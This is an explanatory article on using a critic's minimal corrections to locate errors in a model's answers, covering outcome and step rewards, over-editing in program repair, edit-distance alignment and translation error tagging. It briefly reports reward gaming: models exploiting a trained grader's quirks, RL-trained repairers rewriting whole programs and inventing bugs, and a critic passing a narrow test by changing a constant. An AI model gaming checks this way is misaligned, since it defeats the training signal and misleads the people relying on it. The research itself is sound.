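# Locating errors in a model's answer from a critic's minimal edits

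## What a minimal correction is meant to show

A minimal correction is a rewrite of a wrong answer that changes as few words as possile to make the answer acceptable. Researchers who train language models locate errors by comparing the wrong answer with its rewrite and treating the changed words as the errors. Those words can then guide the model's further training or show a human reader where the mistake is. The technique is one of several attempts to learn more from a wrong answer than that it is wrong.

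### How a model writes an answer, and how training grades it

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the question and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then draws one and adds it to the text. It cannot go back and change a token. It can write that the last line was wrong and start again, as current models often do, but the earlier words remain in the text and continue to influence later ones.

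Take a small problem. An empty tank holds 240 litres. Water flows in at 8 litres a minute and leaks out at 2. How long does the tank take to fill? The net rate is 6 litres a minute, so the right time is 40 minutes. Suppose a model answers:

> Net rate: 8 + 2 = 10. Time: 240 / 10 = 24. Answer: 24.

The model added the leak when it should have subtracted it. The later steps follow correctly from that mistake, since 8 + 2 is 10 and 240 / 10 is 24. The answer has 21 tokens if every word, number and mark counts as one.

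The standard way to train models on problems like this looks only at the end. A checking program compares the final number with the known answer and returns 1 or 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this outcome reward as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer, and describes it as cheap and scalable but sparse. Training then makes the tokens of successful answers more probable and those of failed answers less so.

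In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and every token of the answer receives that same number. Say the model tries the tank problem eight times, subtracts the leak in two attempts and adds it in the other six. Then $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma \approx 0.43$, so each token of a right answer gets about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. In the wrong answers that includes "240 /", which is the correct decision to divide the volume by the rate, and the "10" after "8 + 2 =", which is correct arithmetic. (If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.)

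Averaging fixes part of this. If all eight attempts open with "Net rate: 8", those tokens collect 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero up to rounding, so the opening is not penalized. The 10 and the 24 are still penalized because, like the plus sign, they occur only in the failed attempts. The harm is smaller than these sums suggest, since training barely changes the probability of a token the model was almost certain to write, but the penalties don't distinguish the plus sign from what came after it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, calls the equal split a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter answers. By Zhang's figures, answers have since grown from about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems.

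Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, separately judged every step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. In the solutions with a wrong final answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct, and an outcome reward would have penalised them. It would also have encouraged the 18.2% of steps that were wrong in solutions with a right final answer. The judging was somewhat imprecise, since 18 of the solutions with a wrong final answer had no step marked wrong.

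In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted only the steps before the first error. Of 3,000 failed answers, 88% had at least one such step, and on average these steps made up 34% of the answer. They also let the model continue from these correct openings. On 8 of 30 competition problems, all 32 fresh attempts failed but at least one continuation from a correct opening succeeded. This probably overstates how much the openings help, because each one got 32 further tries and a problem could supply up to 32 openings. Still, the result suggests that failed answers contain work worth keeping.

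The general problem is called credit assignment, which means working out how much each part of an answer contributed to its success or failure. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training on outcomes to playing chess without a coach. The player finds out at the end of each game whether they won, but not which moves decided the result.

### Grading the steps

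An obvious remedy is to grade the working. Process supervision does this by giving training feedback on the individual steps of an answer, usually lines or sentences. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first full comparison of this approach with feedback on final answers alone, done at DeepMind on grade-school word problems much like the tank. A model that learned from written-out human solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, about the same as the 23.5% for a model that learned from final answers alone. But among answers with the right final number, 11.4% of the first model's contained a faulty step, against 19.8% of the second's. These last two figures are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The first ranges from 4.8% if both raters had to object to 18.0% if one was enough, and the second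 from 7.9% to 31.7%.

The DeepMind team also wanted a model that could grade steps by itself, which required labels. They showed annotators the problem, a reference solution (a known correct one) and the model's answer, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect. Each label therefore records whether all the steps up to and including that one are correct, so a late step can be labelled "incorrect" without introducing a new mistake.

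In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems and at a far larger scale. They collected some 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. When this reward model picked the best of many attempts at each test problem, it chose a correct one 78.2% of the time, clearly outperforming a reward model trained on outcomes. The team attributed the difference to credit assignment, since step labels show how many of the first steps were sound and exactly where the first error occurred.

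Lightman and colleagues had their labellers stop at the first wrong step for two reasons. First, this kept the comparison between outcome and process supervision simple. Both give the same information about a correct solution, and both reveal that an incorrect one contains a mistake, so process supervision adds only the mistake's location. Labels on later steps would have increased that advantage. Second, where there is no easily checked final answer, a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so recording the location adds little work.

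Neither of these is a claim about causes. The DeepMind wording comes closer, since the solver would have to undo the step to reach a correct answer. OpenAI stopped at the first wrong step for reasons of experimental fairness and labeling cost. Those reasons leave open whether that step is the source of the failure, meaning the part of the answer, or of the process behind it, whose correction would have prevented the failure.

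Later work gave a better reason for stopping at the first error, which is that "correct" has no clear meaning for the steps after it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of error finding, gives the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number. A step that is valid in itself but false because it builds on an earlier mistake is a carried-over error, and "240 / 10 = 24" is another example. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by labelling only beginnings of answers, never single steps, because a beginning that contains an error still contains it when it is extended.

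*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test for models that reason about sound recordings, also labels the steps that come after an error. A step that only restates the position so far can count as correct, but one that uses the error to reach a conclusion counts as incorrect and is given the same error type as the original mistake. For example, if the model wrongly reports a dog's bark and then picks an answer because of the bark, the second step is also labeled an error about what the recording contains.

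Self-correction is another problem for the convention. A model may make a mistake in its third line, correct it in its tenth and reach the right answer, so the steps after the first error are a mixture of right and wrong. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three publicly available step-graders on two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. One set had no mistakes in the working, and the other had mistakes that the model later corrected. The best grader recognised 98% of the first set as correct and 88% of the second, while the worst fell from 79% to 27%. Yang, He and colleagues propose labelling a later step wrong if it builds on the error, and correct if it repairs the error or begins a sound new approach.

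The first wrong step is still used in training. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a stronger model find that step in each failed answer, and they give the tokens before it a milder score than those from it onward. They argue that judging the rest of the answer adds little information, because it already rests on an invalid beginning.

### From a marked step to a marked word

Step labels from people are reliable but expensive and hard to scale, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The method it proposes trains a model to check steps by rewarding only its verdicts on whole answers. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that when a trained grader supplies the labels, the grader may be biased, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. Step labels are also coarse. In the tank answer, the first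 wrong step is the whole first sentence, which is nine tokens long, and marking it wrong doesn't show what should replace it.

A rewrite supplies both the finer location and the replacement. It needs a critic, which is the model or person that judges or corrects another model's answer. The model that is corrected, and then trains on the result, is the student. The critic is often stronger than the student or has seen a reference solution. Without constraints, such a critic might well solve the problem afresh in its own words, and a comparison with the student's text would then mark differences of phrasing along with errors. The critic is therefore asked for a minimal edit, a correction that changes as few tokens as possible while making the answer acceptable. In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues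 (2024) train a critic to do this as part of their method, RLMEC, and compare it to a teacher correcting homework.

A minimal correction is meant to produce a blame map, which gives each token or step a mark or score for how responsible it is for the failure. An outcome reward also amounts to a blame map, but a flat one that assigns equal blame to all 21 tokens of the tank answer. A minimal edit should assign blame to only a few of them.

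### Two corrections of the tank answer

Which few depends on what "acceptable" means.

| Version | Text | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| Student's answer | Net rate: 8 + 2 = 10. Time: 240 / 10 = 24. Answer: 24. | – |
| Last number corrected | Net rate: 8 + 2 = 10. Time: 240 / 10 = 24. Answer: **40**. | 1 |
| Consistent repair | Net rate: 8 **−** 2 = **6**. Time: 240 / **6** = **40**. Answer: **40**. | 5 |

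The usual measure of the size of an edit is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If an answer only has to pass the checking program, the critic can follow its instructions perfectly by making a single substitution. That edit is nearly useless for locating the error, because it marks only the stated answer, which followed from the working. The working in the corrected text still leads to 24, but the stated answer is now 40.

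A real example from Thinking Machines also shows how a wrong answer can follow from earlier mistakes. A small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, overlooking that the ice would melt. A larger model then penalized each token according to how unlikely it would have been to write that token. The heavily penalized tokens were those that began a misleading line of thought. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

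If "acceptable" requires every line to be true, the repair takes five substitutions: the sign, the 10 in two places and the 24 in two places. This edit does correct the sign, where the error originates, and the other four changes follow from that one. A reader who knows the problem can see this at once, but a comparison of the texts treats all five changes equally, so it assigns four fifths of the blame to numbers that the student calculated correctly given the wrong sign.

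An edit that marked only the origin of the error would change the plus to a minus. The result would not be a correction, because it would contain the false equation "8 − 2 = 10" and the final answer would still be 24. The student based the rest of its answer on the plus sign, so a critic has to make all of it consistent with the minus to produce a coherent text. Choosing the earliest of the five marks would find the origin here, but it would apply the first-wrong-step convention to tokens and add the assumption that whatever comes first is the source.

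So the smallest edit marks only the last symptom, while the consistent edit marks both the original error and its consequences without distinguishing them. They differ in how correcting each would have changed what the student wrote next. If the student had written a minus sign and carried on, it would very probably have reached 6 and 40 without help, whereas correcting the last number fixes nothing else. Comparing the two finished texts doesn't show what the student would have written after a correction.

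## How a critic is made to change little, and how often it does

A critic asked for a minimal correction of the tank answer could write either the one-token edit or the five-token one. Which one it writes depends partly on its instructions and the material supplied with them, so these partly determine the blame map before anyone compares the answer with its correction.

The critic always gets the question and the wrong answer, and may also get a reference solution or a written critique explaining what is wrong. With a reference solution, the critic doesn't have to solve the problem itself, but it may copy the solution's wording. Comparing the edited answer with the original would then mark the student's wording as wrong wherever the critic had replaced it.

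### Requests and orders

The mildest way to make a critic change little is to ask for small changes in the prompt. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of program repair, added the sentence "Please make sure to make minimal changes to the buggy code" to the end of a prompt. RLMEC, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses a two-stage prompt. In both cases, the critic still decides what is wrong and how much has to change.

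A stricter prompt limits what the editor may change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers to a question and write a critique explaining which is better. To test whether the critiques were useful, they gave each one to an editor, along with the question and both answers. Their prompt tells the editor that it is "FORBIDDEN from answering the question". If the critique calls a fact or calculation wrong, the editor may replace that single piece of information. Otherwise, it may change only what the critique orders, and it must leave any other errors it notices uncorrected. Before replying, the editor must check that the critique covers every change.

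*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses this prompt almost word for word and adds some rules about the output. The editor must return one complete answer without solving the question from scratch. If the critique lists nothing to fix, the editor must return the preferred answer unchanged.

There is some indirect evidence that the editor keeps to the critique. In the test by Wang and colleagues, a small model solved 62.9% of 500 competition problems. The figure rose to 68.4% after their system selected the two best attempts and edited them. The editor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could have solved most of the remaining problems by itself, so it seems not to have fixed everything it could. But both teams scored the edited answers on whether they were right or preferred, not on how closely the editor had kept to the critique. They used the edits only to test critiques, never as blame maps.

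Such an edit would add little to the critique as a blame map. If the editor is given the tank answer and the critique "the leak should be subtracted", then under a strict reading of the rules it changes only the plus sign. That marks the source of the error exactly, although the rest of the answer no longer fits the corrected step. If the critique is "the answer should be 40", the editor changes only the last number. In both cases the critique has already located the error, and the editor only marks that location in the text.

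The blame map is then only as good as the critique. Wang and colleagues compared model-written critiques with human ones on a set of general questions. Even when the model picked the better answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025. Some made false objections, while others were accurate but focused on trivial faults and missed the main one. An editor that followed either kind of critique would mark the wrong words.

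### Smallest, subject to what?

A request for the smallest edit is incomplete by itself, because the smallest edit is no edit at all. It needs a second condition that says when the result is acceptable. If $y$ is the wrong answer, the critic is looking for

$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y'} \; d(y, y') \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(y') = 1,$$

where $d$ is the edit distance and $A$ is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for any other. In mathematics, $A$ might require a right final answer or valid steps throughout. For a program, it usually requires that the program pass a set of tests.

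For the tank answer, the first of the two mathematical conditions led to one change and the second to five. A condition in between shows how easily the marks can miss the error. Suppose a checker verifies the arithmetic in each equation and confirms that the stated answer matches the last result. Three substitutions are enough to satisfy it:

> Net rate: 8 + 2 = 10. Time: 240 / **6** = **40**. Answer: **40**.

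Both equations are true and the answer is right. But the 6 is unjustified, and the critic hasn't changed the plus sign, which was the student's only real mistake. To force a change there, the condition must require each step to follow from the question and the earlier steps, which is much harder to check automatically than arithmetic.

Programs make this easier. Here is the same mistake as code:

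```
def fill_time(volume, inflow, leak):
    return volume / (inflow + leak)
```

Changing the plus to a minus repairs the whole function, because the computer recalculates all the later numbers and the critic doesn't have to correct them. A minimal edit to a program can therefore mark only the source of an error, which makes program repair a favourable case for the method.

Even here the condition has to be strict enough. If the only test is that a volume of 240 litres, with 8 litres a minute flowing in and 2 flowing out, should give 40 minutes, the critic could instead replace `volume` with 400. That is also a one-token edit, and it passes because 400 / 10 is 40. A second test with different numbers would rule it out.

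### How much critics change when the right fix is known

Another advantage of program repair is that researchers can plant the error themselves and so know a small fix in advance. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short, working Python functions and planted one or two small bugs in each, such as a "<" in place of "<=" or a loop that runs one step too far. They kept only functions that then failed their tests. Undoing the bugs requires editing a single token in 50.2% of the tasks and at most two in 91.8%, while the average function has about 110 tokens.

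They then asked models to fix the functions and measured over-editing, which means changing more than the correction requires. Let $C$ be the function with the bug, $G$ the version with the bug undone and $M$ the model's version. The excess distance is

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C),$$

where $d$ is here the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer of the two versions. A score of zero means that the model changed as much as the known fix does. Only repairs that passed the tests count.

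Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the average excess was 0.195. For a function of average length, that is more than 20 extra changed tokens when one or two would be enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, set to high reasoning effort, repaired 82.3% of the functions, but its excess was 0.299, over four times that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also had a high pass rate, so a model can repair code well without over-editing.

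Zhu and colleagues next added a clause asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The excess fell in all 50 settings, to an average of 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 improved most, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Opus 4.7 hardly changed. Even with the clause, the average model changed far more than it needed to.

Asking a critic to change little can also make its repairs less successful. When Ke and colleagues added their request to repair tasks in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, GPT-4's success rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 56.7% to 68.0%. Both models are old now, but because the effects differed, it seems worth testing the wording on the critic one plans to use.

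### What over-editing does to a blame map

In an extreme case from Zhu and colleagues, one line of a function needed a small correction. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the input, converted data types and handled missing values. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

The 60 new lines can't mark any of the student's words as wrong in a blame map, because they aren't part of the student's text. The map's errors come from the deletions, which mark five of the student's lines as wrong when at most one needed correcting.

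Over-editing of both kinds is common. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 successful repairs that changed far more than they needed to. In 64.2% of them, the repairing model had added broad checks or fallbacks, and in 63.2% it had solved the task again instead of patching the existing code. Some repairs did both. Solving the task again is probably worse for a blame map because it replaces working code.

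Some large edits are legitimate. In a manual check of 100 successful repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. The planted fix isn't always the smallest. One model trained by Zhu and colleagues changed fewer tokens than the planted fix in 21.3% of its correct repairs of unfamiliar bugs. A program can also often be fixed in more than one place. In the tank function, the critic could subtract the leak in the formula, or it could keep the formula and store the leak as a negative number, so two critics could produce different blame maps without either over-editing.

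Edit distance measures how much a critic changed, but not which changes were necessary for the repair. The Precise Debugging Benchmark (PDB) measures edit precision, the share of edited lines that were necessary. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex passes 76% of the PDB tasks, but that only 40% of the lines it edits are necessary, so treating every edited line as an error would be wrong for 60% of them.

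### Rewarding correct repairs makes the edits worse

Ke and colleagues used GRPO to train two open coding models from Alibaba on repair tasks, rewarding them whenever the repaired program passed its tests. The models got better at repairing programs, but their edits kept growing. Eventually the edit distance, counted in lines, exceeded 60% of the length of the original program.

Ke and colleagues also counted precise repairs, which pass the tests with an edit no larger than the reference repair. On Verilog, the larger model's success rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, while its precise repairs fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. On Python, its success rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, and its precise repairs fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. The smaller model was an exception on Python, where its precise repairs stayed at about 34%. The reward is the same for a one-token fix and a complete rewrite, so training doesn't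 favour the smaller edit. If a model can't tell where the bug is, rewriting may be the safer way to pass the tests.

Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in three newer models, though the number of edited lines is a less reliable sign of it. The smallest model's average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines during training. On new tasks, the two smaller models edited slightly fewer lines than before training. But edit precision fell in all three models, so a larger share of their changes was unnecessary.

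The same training also made the models more likely to invent bugs. Zhan and colleagues gave them 1,512 correct programs to fix. The smallest model left 30.6% of these unchanged before training and only 19.3% after. In a blame map, a critic that finds an error whenever someone asks for one will mark words in correct answers too. The rule in Li and colleagues' prompt about returning an answer unchanged guards against this only when the critique hasn't invented a fault.

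### Penalising size and checking location

One remedy is to penalise large edits. Ke and colleagues lower the reward for a successful repair if its edit is large compared with those in other successful attempts at the same task. They apply the penalty only when the model already solves that task often enough, so that it doesn't learn to make small edits that fail. On Verilog, this raised the larger model's rate of precise repairs to 68.1%. The model passed 68.7% of tasks, so almost every successful repair was also small.

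Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a simpler rule. A failed repair scores −0.2, and a successful one scores 0.1 minus its excess distance, so a successful repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a failure. On kinds of bug absent from training, the model's average excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 for a model rewarded only for correctness, and its success rate was slightly higher. On real Java bugs, the trained model changed 35 tokens on average instead of 52, with almost the same success rate of only about 7%.

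Teaching the model to copy the planted fixes worked much less well. It then repaired 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had seen, but only 45.8% of bugs of new kinds, so it seems to have memorised how to undo particular changes.

Zhan and colleagues argue that edit size is the wrong thing to reward. Using 16 attempts at each task, they measured the correlation between making small edits and passing the tests. It was only 0.13 for one model and 0.14 for another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

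The tank function shows why the relationship is so weak. A critic could change the plus to a minus, the plus to a multiplication sign, or the division sign to a multiplication sign. All three are one-token edits, but only the first is right. Leaving the function alone is the smallest edit, and it always fails. A critic that rewrites the function with a separate line for the net rate and a check that the tank is actually filling will pass, despite making a much larger edit. A small edit helps locate an error only if it is in the right place, which can't be determined from its size.

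Their alternative, PreciseCoder, checks the location of each edit. It starts from the reference repair and replaces the fix for one planted bug with the model's own changes for that bug. If the program still passes its tests, the model has repaired that bug. The method then looks for the smallest part of those changes that is still enough. With some details omitted, the edit precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{edited lines needed for the successful fixes}}{\text{all edited lines}}.$$

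A model that edits ten lines when one would have been enough scores 10%. The reward combines this score with the share of bugs repaired and whether the whole program passes.

The results below compare training on test results alone, Ke and colleagues' size penalty, and PreciseCoder. They also include GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model that Zhan and colleagues tested without further training.

| Model | Training | Tasks passed | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left unchanged |
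|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None added | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| | Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| | Size penalty | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
| | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% |
| | Tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% |
| | Size penalty | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% |
| | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |
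| GPT-5.6 Sol | None added | 86.1% | 61.5% | 4.1 | 48.0% |

Checking locations works best, but the size penalty gives most of the improvement. For the larger model, the two methods differ by about two points in both success rate and precision, which is not much more than the variation between repeated runs of the smaller models. The case against penalising size is stronger for an intermediate model with 9 billion parameters, which passed 63.9% of tasks after training on tests alone, 62.5% with PreciseCoder and 59.3% with the size penalty. A size penalty can evidently work even when size correlates only weakly with success, provided that the model also has to pass the tests.

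Neither method eliminates unnecessary edits. After PreciseCoder training, between a fifth and a third of the edited lines were still unnecessary, on tasks where each bug was confined to one line. PreciseCoder training also needs a reference repair and tests that can check each change separately. These are available for programs with planted bugs, but written solutions to mathematics problems usually lack them.

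An edit can get a perfect score and still mark more than the source of the error. If every step has to be valid, all five token changes in the repair of the tank answer are necessary, so its edit precision would be 100% even though only one of them marks the source.

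## How two versions of a text become marked words

After a critic writes its correction, a program compares the corrected text with the student's answer to find which tokens changed. The critic usually returns only the new text, so the program has to infer the edits. The program can mark the wrong token even when the correction is perfect.

### Finding the cheapest edits

The program looks for the smallest set of edits that turns the student's text into the critic's. The standard method starts with the beginnings of the two texts and extends them one token at a time. Let the student's tokens be $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the critic's $b_1, \dots, b_n$, and let $D_{i,j}$ be the edit distance between the student's first $i$ tokens and the critic's first $j$. Turning $i$ tokens into nothing takes $i$ deletions, and producing $j$ tokens from nothing takes $j$ insertions, so $D_{i,0} = i$ and $D_{0,j}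 = j$. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

$$D_{i,j} = \min \begin{cases} D_{i-1,j} + 1 & \text{(delete } a_i\text{)} \\ D_{i,j-1} + 1 & \text{(insert } b_j\text{)} \\ D_{i-1,j-1} + [a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(keep or substitute } a_i\text{)} \end{cases}$$

The bracket is 0 if the two tokens are the same and 1 if they differ, so keeping a token adds no edits and substituting it adds one.

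Here is the full table for the first equation of the tank answer, with the student's tokens down the side and the critic's along the top.

| | (start) | 8 | − | 2 | = | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| + | 2 | 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| = | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | **2** |

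The bottom right cell gives the edit distance, 2. To recover the edits, the program traces back from that cell through the cells that produced each value. A step up deletes a token, a step left inserts one, and a diagonal step keeps or substitutes one. The path in bold is entirely diagonal. It keeps three tokens and substitutes the 10 and the plus sign, so the blame map marks those two.

For two answers of 30,000 tokens each, the table would have about 900 million cells, but programs can skip most of them when the texts are nearly the same.

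### Where the marks are arbitrary or missing

Several paths can tie for the fewest edits. Suppose an editor corrects "very very good" to "very good". Deleting either "very" is enough, so which one is deleted depends on how the program breaks ties.

The same thing happens if a student subtracts the leak twice and writes "8 − 2 − 2 = 4". Correcting this to "8 − 2 = 6" takes two deletions and a substitution. The program can delete the first "− 2", the last "− 2", or the "2 −" in the middle. Each choice gives the same corrected text but a different blame map. Since the student writes from left to right and "8 − 2" was correct so far, it makes most sense to blame the last "− 2". A program that keeps the earliest tokens it can will do this, but edit distance alone gives no reason to prefer that rule.

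Omissions are harder to handle. Suppose the question asks for the time in seconds, and the student writes:

> Net rate: 8 − 2 = 6. Time: 240 / 6 = 40. Answer: 40.

The critic adds the missing conversion:

> Net rate: 8 − 2 = 6. Time: 240 / 6 = 40. **40 × 60 = 2400.** Answer: **2400**.

Six of the seven edits are insertions, which mark nothing in the student's text because the student wrote nothing at those points. The only marked token is the last 40, which the student copied correctly from the step before. The comparison counts the word "Answer" as correct because the critic kept it, though one could argue for blaming that word because the student wrote it where the conversion should have begun.

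Ordinary edit distance also has no operation for moving text. If a critic moves a ten-token sentence past a longer one, the program may have to delete all ten tokens and insert them again, which marks all ten as wrong. Edit distance doesn't account for meaning either. Replacing "Time" with "Duration" counts as one edit, and so does replacing the plus sign with a minus.

Finally, the marks depend on the unit of comparison. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so changing 24 to 40 takes two edits. The program can substitute both digits, or it can delete the 2, keep the 4 and insert a 0 after it, which marks only the 2 in the original number. Larger units can mark too much. If each sentence of the tank answer counts as a step, the consistent repair changes all three steps, so they all receive equal blame, as they would with an outcome reward.

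### Tagging the words that translators change

This practice has been tested longest in machine translation. For more than a decade, the annual WMT conference has run contests in quality estimation, the task of judging a translation without a known correct one to compare it with. In the word-level version, a system learns from labelled examples to predict which words are wrong. Researchers have mostly got these examples from post-editing, in which a human translator corrects the machine's output. Here the translator acts as the critic and the translation system as the student.

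*Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (2021) sets out the tagging rule. A program aligns the machine translation with its corrected version at the smallest edit distance. Each word of the machine translation gets the tag BAD if the alignment deletes or substitutes it, and OK otherwise. Each gap between words also gets a tag, which is BAD if the translator inserted at least one word there. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a widely used dataset of post-edited translations, also tags the gaps before the first word and after the last.

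Gap tags would help with the missing conversion in the tank answer by marking the place between "40" and "Answer". They wouldn't show what was missing, not even whether it was a comma or an entire argument.

Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues also tag the words of the original sentence. A second program matches these words to the words of the translation. An original word is BAD if it has no match, or if the translator removed the word it matched. This rule doesn't establish that the word caused an error, although they describe the tags as indicating which words did. The tag also doesn't show what kind of repair the translation needs. *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (2022) gives an example in which the machine translated "white" as "black" and left out "dogs". Both original words are tagged BAD, although the translation needs a replacement for "black" and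 an insertion for "dogs".

The choice of unit matters in translation too. In *Levenshtein Training for Word-level Quality Estimation*, Ding, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021) computed tags on the pieces of words that a language model processes, then converted these to tags on whole words, which introduced an error of about 10%. In other languages, whole words can be too coarse a unit. Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) point out in *INDICQE-APE*, a collection of translations mostly involving Indian languages, that a single word in a language like Malayalam can express what takes several words in English. One wrong ending then makes the entire word BAD.

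### Changed words are often not errors

The basic objection to these tags is that a tagged word need not be an error, because correcting one error may mean changing several related words. In the tank answer, for example, one wrong sign led to five changes. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' report on a contest, makes this objection and adds that the programs that align the two texts make the problem worse.

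One of their examples is a machine translation from Romanian:

> Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal.

The translator changed it to:

> On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians.

The post-editing tags mark every word of the machine translation as BAD, mainly because the date moved to the front. When the Eval4NLP organisers asked three people to highlight the errors, all three chose "withdrawal", two chose "Austria" and "in", and one chose "20" and "August".

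A tie between two equally short sets of edits may also have affected which words were marked. Turning the first sentence into the second takes at least 12 edits. One way to do it in 12 is to substitute all ten words, keep the full stop and insert two tokens. Another keeps "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing". A program that counts each substitution as two edits would have to keep those three words, so whether they look like errors depends on a setting unrelated to translation.

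In *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested the tags on a larger scale. They took MLQE-PE's translations from English into German and Chinese and asked trained translators to mark the errors without seeing the post-edits. Two translators marked each sentence, and if they disagreed, the sentence went to another pair, until a pair agreed. The share of words marked as wrong was lower than in the original tags by about two thirds or more.

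| Translation | Study | BAD according to post-edits | Marked as wrong by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian to English | Eval4NLP | 26% | 18% |
| Romanian to English | Eval4NLP | 22% | 13% |
| English to German | Yang and colleagues | 28% | 10% |
| English to Chinese | Yang and colleagues | 54% | 17% |

The difference is larger for whole sentences. Yang and colleagues set aside 1,000 Chinese translations for validation. The translators found nothing wrong with 499 of them, but only 5 had no BAD words under the post-editing tags. For German, the numbers were 468 and 78.

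Part of the gap comes from the instructions. The translators had to mark errors of meaning and grammar but ignore minor mismatches, such as synonyms and punctuation, that a post-editor may well have improved. Human marks are also an imperfect standard. In the Eval4NLP data, annotators' agreement on translated words was 0.45 for Estonian and 0.67 for Romanian, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

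Still, the two kinds of label seem to differ in more than strictness. Yang and colleagues trained one model on the Chinese post-editing tags and another on the translators' marks, then compared the predictions of both with the translators' marks on new sentences. The first model reached a Matthews correlation of 0.22 and the second 0.46. (This measure is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

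They attribute the conflict to two causes. First, post-editors often swap in a better synonym or reorder a sentence for style, so the program tags good words as BAD. Second, when a whole clause is wrong, the program still finds a few words in it that happen to match the correction, and it doesn't tag those as BAD. In one sentence, the machine wrote that a man "was bumped on the hook" when he had been impaled on hooks. The translators marked the whole clause as an error, while the program tagged only parts of it.

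Editors can also miss errors. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) compared post-edits with separately written reference translations and found that some editors rewrote translations that were already adequate and fluent, while others left mistakes in place, for example where the machine had changed the name of a piece of software. A mistake that nobody edits then counts as correct. When people marked errors instead of rewriting, they were less prone to overcorrect because they had fewer ways to change the text.

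### The size of an edit and the seriousness of an error

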